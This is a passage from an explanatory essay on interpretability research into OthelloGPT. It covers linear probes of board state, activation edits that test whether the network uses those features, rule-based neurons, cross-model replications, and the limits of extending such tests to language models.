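The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No choice of a, b and c can therefore put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. A linear probe can still detect which squares are empty. About 47% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that identified every empty square but picked disc colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, close to the linear probes' error rate.

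Researchers must choose a property before training a probe, so a failed probe is evidence only against the network representing that property. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Their hypothetical example is a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. We could say that it represents distance nonlinearly or that it represents squared distance linearly, and the second description might be more natural if the network computes gravity.

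The new labels also have a close alternative. Nanda and colleagues decided whose turn it was by whether the move number was odd or even. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, points out that this is sometimes wrong, because a player with no legal move has to pass, so the opponent moves twice in a row. "Belongs to the player to move" and "belongs to the player who normally has odd-numbered moves" agree until someone passes. Passes are rare enough that a probe could score well with either definition, so only positions after a pass can distinguish them.

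### Editing one square

The probes can decode the board from the network's activations. To test whether the network uses this information to predict moves, Li and colleagues used gradient descent to change the activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the new board. They repeated the edit at several layers because later layers could otherwise bring back information about the original board. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

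To score each edit, the researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the new board. They counted the illegal moves among these predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The first column of numbers in the table compares the network's original predictions with the new board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
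| Li and colleagues: the same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: empty a filled square | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Every illegal move among the top predictions takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per case over 1,000 cases therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

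The unreachable boards are especially informative because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned from examples which moves are legal on them. It must be combining the states of individual squares in roughly the way the rules require.

These edits don't copy values from another game, so they may produce activations that the network never computes on its own. A hidden pathway of the kind Grant and colleagues describe could in principle cause the effect, but that seems unlikely because the pathway would have to produce the correct legal moves for hundreds of different boards. The probes also learned only from the states of the squares, not from the network's output, so the method couldn't search for edits that merely gave the right answer.

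Still, this is stronger evidence of control than of use at ordinary values. To run a test like Che and Li's, researchers could find two games of equal length whose boards differ in one square and exchange only the values along that square's directions. They could then measure how much of the difference in predicted moves transfers with those values.

Baldwin went further and replaced the entire activation at one layer with a vector calculated from a different game's board. This could have destroyed everything in the activation that the board probes don't detect. Yet after replacements in the middle layers, the network still mostly separated legal moves from illegal ones. In about 28,000 such tests, the edits worked best at layers 4 and 5, so the layer where the probes were most accurate, layer 6, was again not the best place to edit.

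Baldwin also found that a probe can decode a property that plays no obvious part in the network's task. In a new set of games, each player preferred moves near one corner of the board. A probe could identify the preferred corner with 93% accuracy from the activations of a network trained only on random games, where no player had a preference. Discs tend to cluster near the preferred corner, so information about the board also indicates which corner is preferred.

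### Late in the game

If the network always computed the board and then used it to choose legal moves, a correct board should appear in an earlier layer than a correct set of moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by reading the board and the predicted moves at every layer. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The same pattern appeared when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

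So the network must have another way to find legal moves late in the game, possibly a simple one. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so information about which squares are empty and what surrounds them could sometimes be enough. The board features still matter at this stage, because edits after move 30 worked almost as well as earlier ones. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler mechanisms in the early layers may produce a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board features.

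The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. Either the network no longer needs a perfect representation of the board, or it relies on other methods because it can't reliably compute one. The probes and edits can't distinguish these explanations.

### The board or the legal moves

The network has to predict legal moves, so a feature labelled "this disc is mine" might instead represent something about which moves are legal. The two are closely related but not equivalent, because different boards can have the same legal moves.

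The edits give a good reason to prefer the view that the feature represents the board. The table covers only a line of four squares, A to D, and shows what happens when the disc on C changes from "yours" to "mine".

| A | B | D | Legal moves if C is "yours" | Legal moves if C is "mine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yours | Empty | None | A |
| Mine | Yours | Empty | D | None |

In the first case the change makes a move legal, and in the second it makes one illegal. A feature that represented a fixed set of legal moves would change the predictions in the same way every time. The directions that Nanda and colleagues found change the predictions correctly on a wide range of boards, as we would expect if each direction represents the state of a square and later layers combine it with the states of other squares.

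Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, separated the board from the rules more directly by training networks on two games at once. One was ordinary Othello. In the other, a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. They trained probes on ordinary Othello and used the probes' directions to edit the networks' representation of the board in the second game. These edits worked nearly as well as edits using probes trained on the second game. If the directions had stood for what is legal in ordinary Othello, the edits should have promoted the wrong moves in the second game.

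The edits made large changes at all eight layers, so the same uncertainty remains about whether their results apply to ordinary values. The inductive bias tests also suggest that Othello networks partly group boards by their legal moves when learning a new task. A network could use the states of squares to predict moves without making those states equally available for other purposes.

Another interpretation, that the features represent facts about past moves, is harder to exclude. In any legal game, the moves determine the board, so "this disc is mine" is true exactly when "the moves so far leave this disc mine" is true. The unreachable boards are weak evidence against this interpretation, because no complete move history corresponds to them. But each square's feature could still represent a fact about past moves, even if no single game could make all of those facts true.

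The connection to a physical board also depends on the convention that each token stands for a particular square, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists among its "bridge principles". Chawla and colleagues trained a network on two copies of Othello that used different tokens for the same squares. After a suitable rotation, the two sets of board directions had an average similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network's internal layout therefore doesn't depend on what the squares are called. The same layout would also match just as well if the whole board were turned through 180 degrees and every square renamed. The match supports a claim about which squares are in line with each other, but the convention is still needed to identify one of them as A1.

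### Whether the match explains success

The single-square edits also test whether the match between the network's board and the real one explains the network's success, because each edit makes the network's board wrong by a known amount. The rules of Othello determine how many mistakes this should cause. Li and colleagues report that their edits changed an average of 2.12 entries in the set of legal moves, so a network that follows the edited board will make about two mistakes on the real one.

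Li and colleagues also measured how much each square contributed to a prediction by editing the squares one at a time and recording how the probability of the network's top move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also had an effect in the network trained on expert games, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

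The three networks in the earlier table fit the same pattern, since the ones with more accurate boards made fewer illegal predictions. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because the networks differ in their training as well as in their boards. The network trained on expert games is also less reliable than its error rate suggests. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which this network predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa's team replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid.

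Together, these results are good evidence that the network trained on random games exploits a structural correspondence with the board. Its later layers respond to relations among squares, and its success depends on whether it represents those squares correctly. None of the map-like layouts in language models has passed a test this direct.

### Many local rules

The network has eight layers and a game of Othello can have 60 moves, so the network can't update the board after each move as a person can. How it computes the board is therefore a separate question from whether it represents the board.

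*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2024 analysis that found many neurons follow rules about a few particular squares. One such rule is roughly "if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as 'theirs'". The rule can be wrong, because the player may have trapped discs along a different line and left B4 unchanged. Other neurons then have to correct the mistake. Some neurons in the middle and later layers instead detect patterns that make a specific move legal.

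Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For every neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons like these with their trees' predictions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

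The researchers also tested whether the neurons do what their rules describe. A move can be legal because of a pattern along a diagonal, for example, or along a row. They removed the neurons for one such pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of a move that was legal because of that pattern fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. So the neurons have specific effects, but the network usually has other ways to find the same move.

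These findings are evidence against the network applying one compact set of rules everywhere on the board, but not against it representing the board, because many unreliable local rules can together produce an accurate representation. Some people nevertheless take them to show that the network has a collection of tricks instead of a world model. The rules that Singh and colleagues found even take the states of squares as inputs, and trees that used the probes' readings predicted the neurons' activations about as well as trees that used the true board.

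The evidence that the network matches the game's states is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matches the game's dynamics. This matters in unfamiliar games, where a network with one general rule for trapping discs should make the same kinds of mistake everywhere on the board, while a network with many local rules could fail in one corner and succeed in another.

### The same game in seven language models

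In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, so the ability to predict legal moves doesn't depend on one architecture. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they made an error in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases.

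Yuan and Søgaard also claim considerably stronger evidence than earlier work that such models learn the board. Their main evidence is that different models' activations become similar after a linear map, with scores between 69% and 97%. However, they measured this on versions trained with only 20,000 games. On random games, those versions' top predictions were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so the models can't have shared both a very accurate board and the correct rules.

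As with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, agreement between models doesn't show what they represent. Two models could be similar because both track which moves tend to follow which. Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit the networks' representation of any square, so their study is a good replication of the networks' skill but adds less evidence that the networks represent the board than the earlier interventions did.

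### Wrong squares and illegal moves

Training rewarded the network for predicting moves in legal games, and the accuracy of its board features helps explain how it predicts them. On Shea's account, this gives the features a standard of correctness. If the feature for a square indicates "mine" when the disc is the opponent's, it misrepresents the square.

Baldwin produced an error of this kind by accident. In one position, changing the disc on A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves. But the directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit also changed B2, and the network gave a low probability to B4. That move was still legal on the board Baldwin intended, but it was illegal on the board that the probe now found in the activations. Baldwin notes that the overlap might be in the network's own features, or the probe might have learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

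This shows that a wrong square can cause a wrong prediction. Whether the network's own illegal moves happen for this reason is less clear. Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 games by choosing each move at random according to its own probabilities. About 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move, or roughly 0.2% of all moves. (This is higher than the 0.01% for top predictions because random choice sometimes selects an unlikely move.)

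They sort illegal moves into three types: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Each type suggests a different mistake about the game. A move to an occupied square might mean the network treated the square as empty. A move that only the opponent could make might mean it mistook whose turn it was. Baldwin caused something like this mistake about turns by reversing an early-layer direction for whose turn it was. The later layers then rebuilt most of the board from the other player's point of view, and the network mostly predicted that player's moves.

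The overall error rates suggest that a wrong square seldom comes with an illegal move. Cao and colleagues' linear probe was right about 99.4% of squares, so it got an average of about 0.4 squares wrong in each position. If every wrong square produced an illegal top prediction, such predictions would be thousands of times more common than they are. Many squares don't affect whether the top move is legal, and the probe, rather than the network, may have made some of the errors.

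Harding's test for misrepresentation could settle the matter. For each illegal move the network makes without intervention, researchers would check whether the move is legal on the board the probe reads. If it is, they would correct the wrong square and see whether the illegal move disappears. Cao and colleagues trained a probe that detects illegal moves with 89% accuracy, but they leave causal tests to future work. The case for misrepresentation therefore rests mostly on errors researchers introduced.

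### Why language is harder

Othello makes these tests possible because researchers know the complete state of the game. They can label all 64 squares in any position without error, and there are only three possible labels for each square. Researchers have no such list of alternatives for a feature in a language model, and the right property may be one that nobody has considered. Even in Othello, the first researchers chose labels that hid the linear structure.

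The task is also unusually clear because the moves that can come next in random games are exactly the legal ones, so a good prediction of the text is also correct about the game. For a language model, predicting the text well and being correct about the world can conflict, as in Williams's example of predicting "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital.

Most importantly, the rules of Othello determine everything that should follow from an edit, even if no game could produce the edited board. Suppose researchers instead changed a language model's hemisphere feature for Oslo from northern to southern. January should become a summer month there, but no rule specifies whether Norway should move too, or whether the model should treat the sentence as fiction. Researchers would have to decide which answers to count as errors before they could score the edit.
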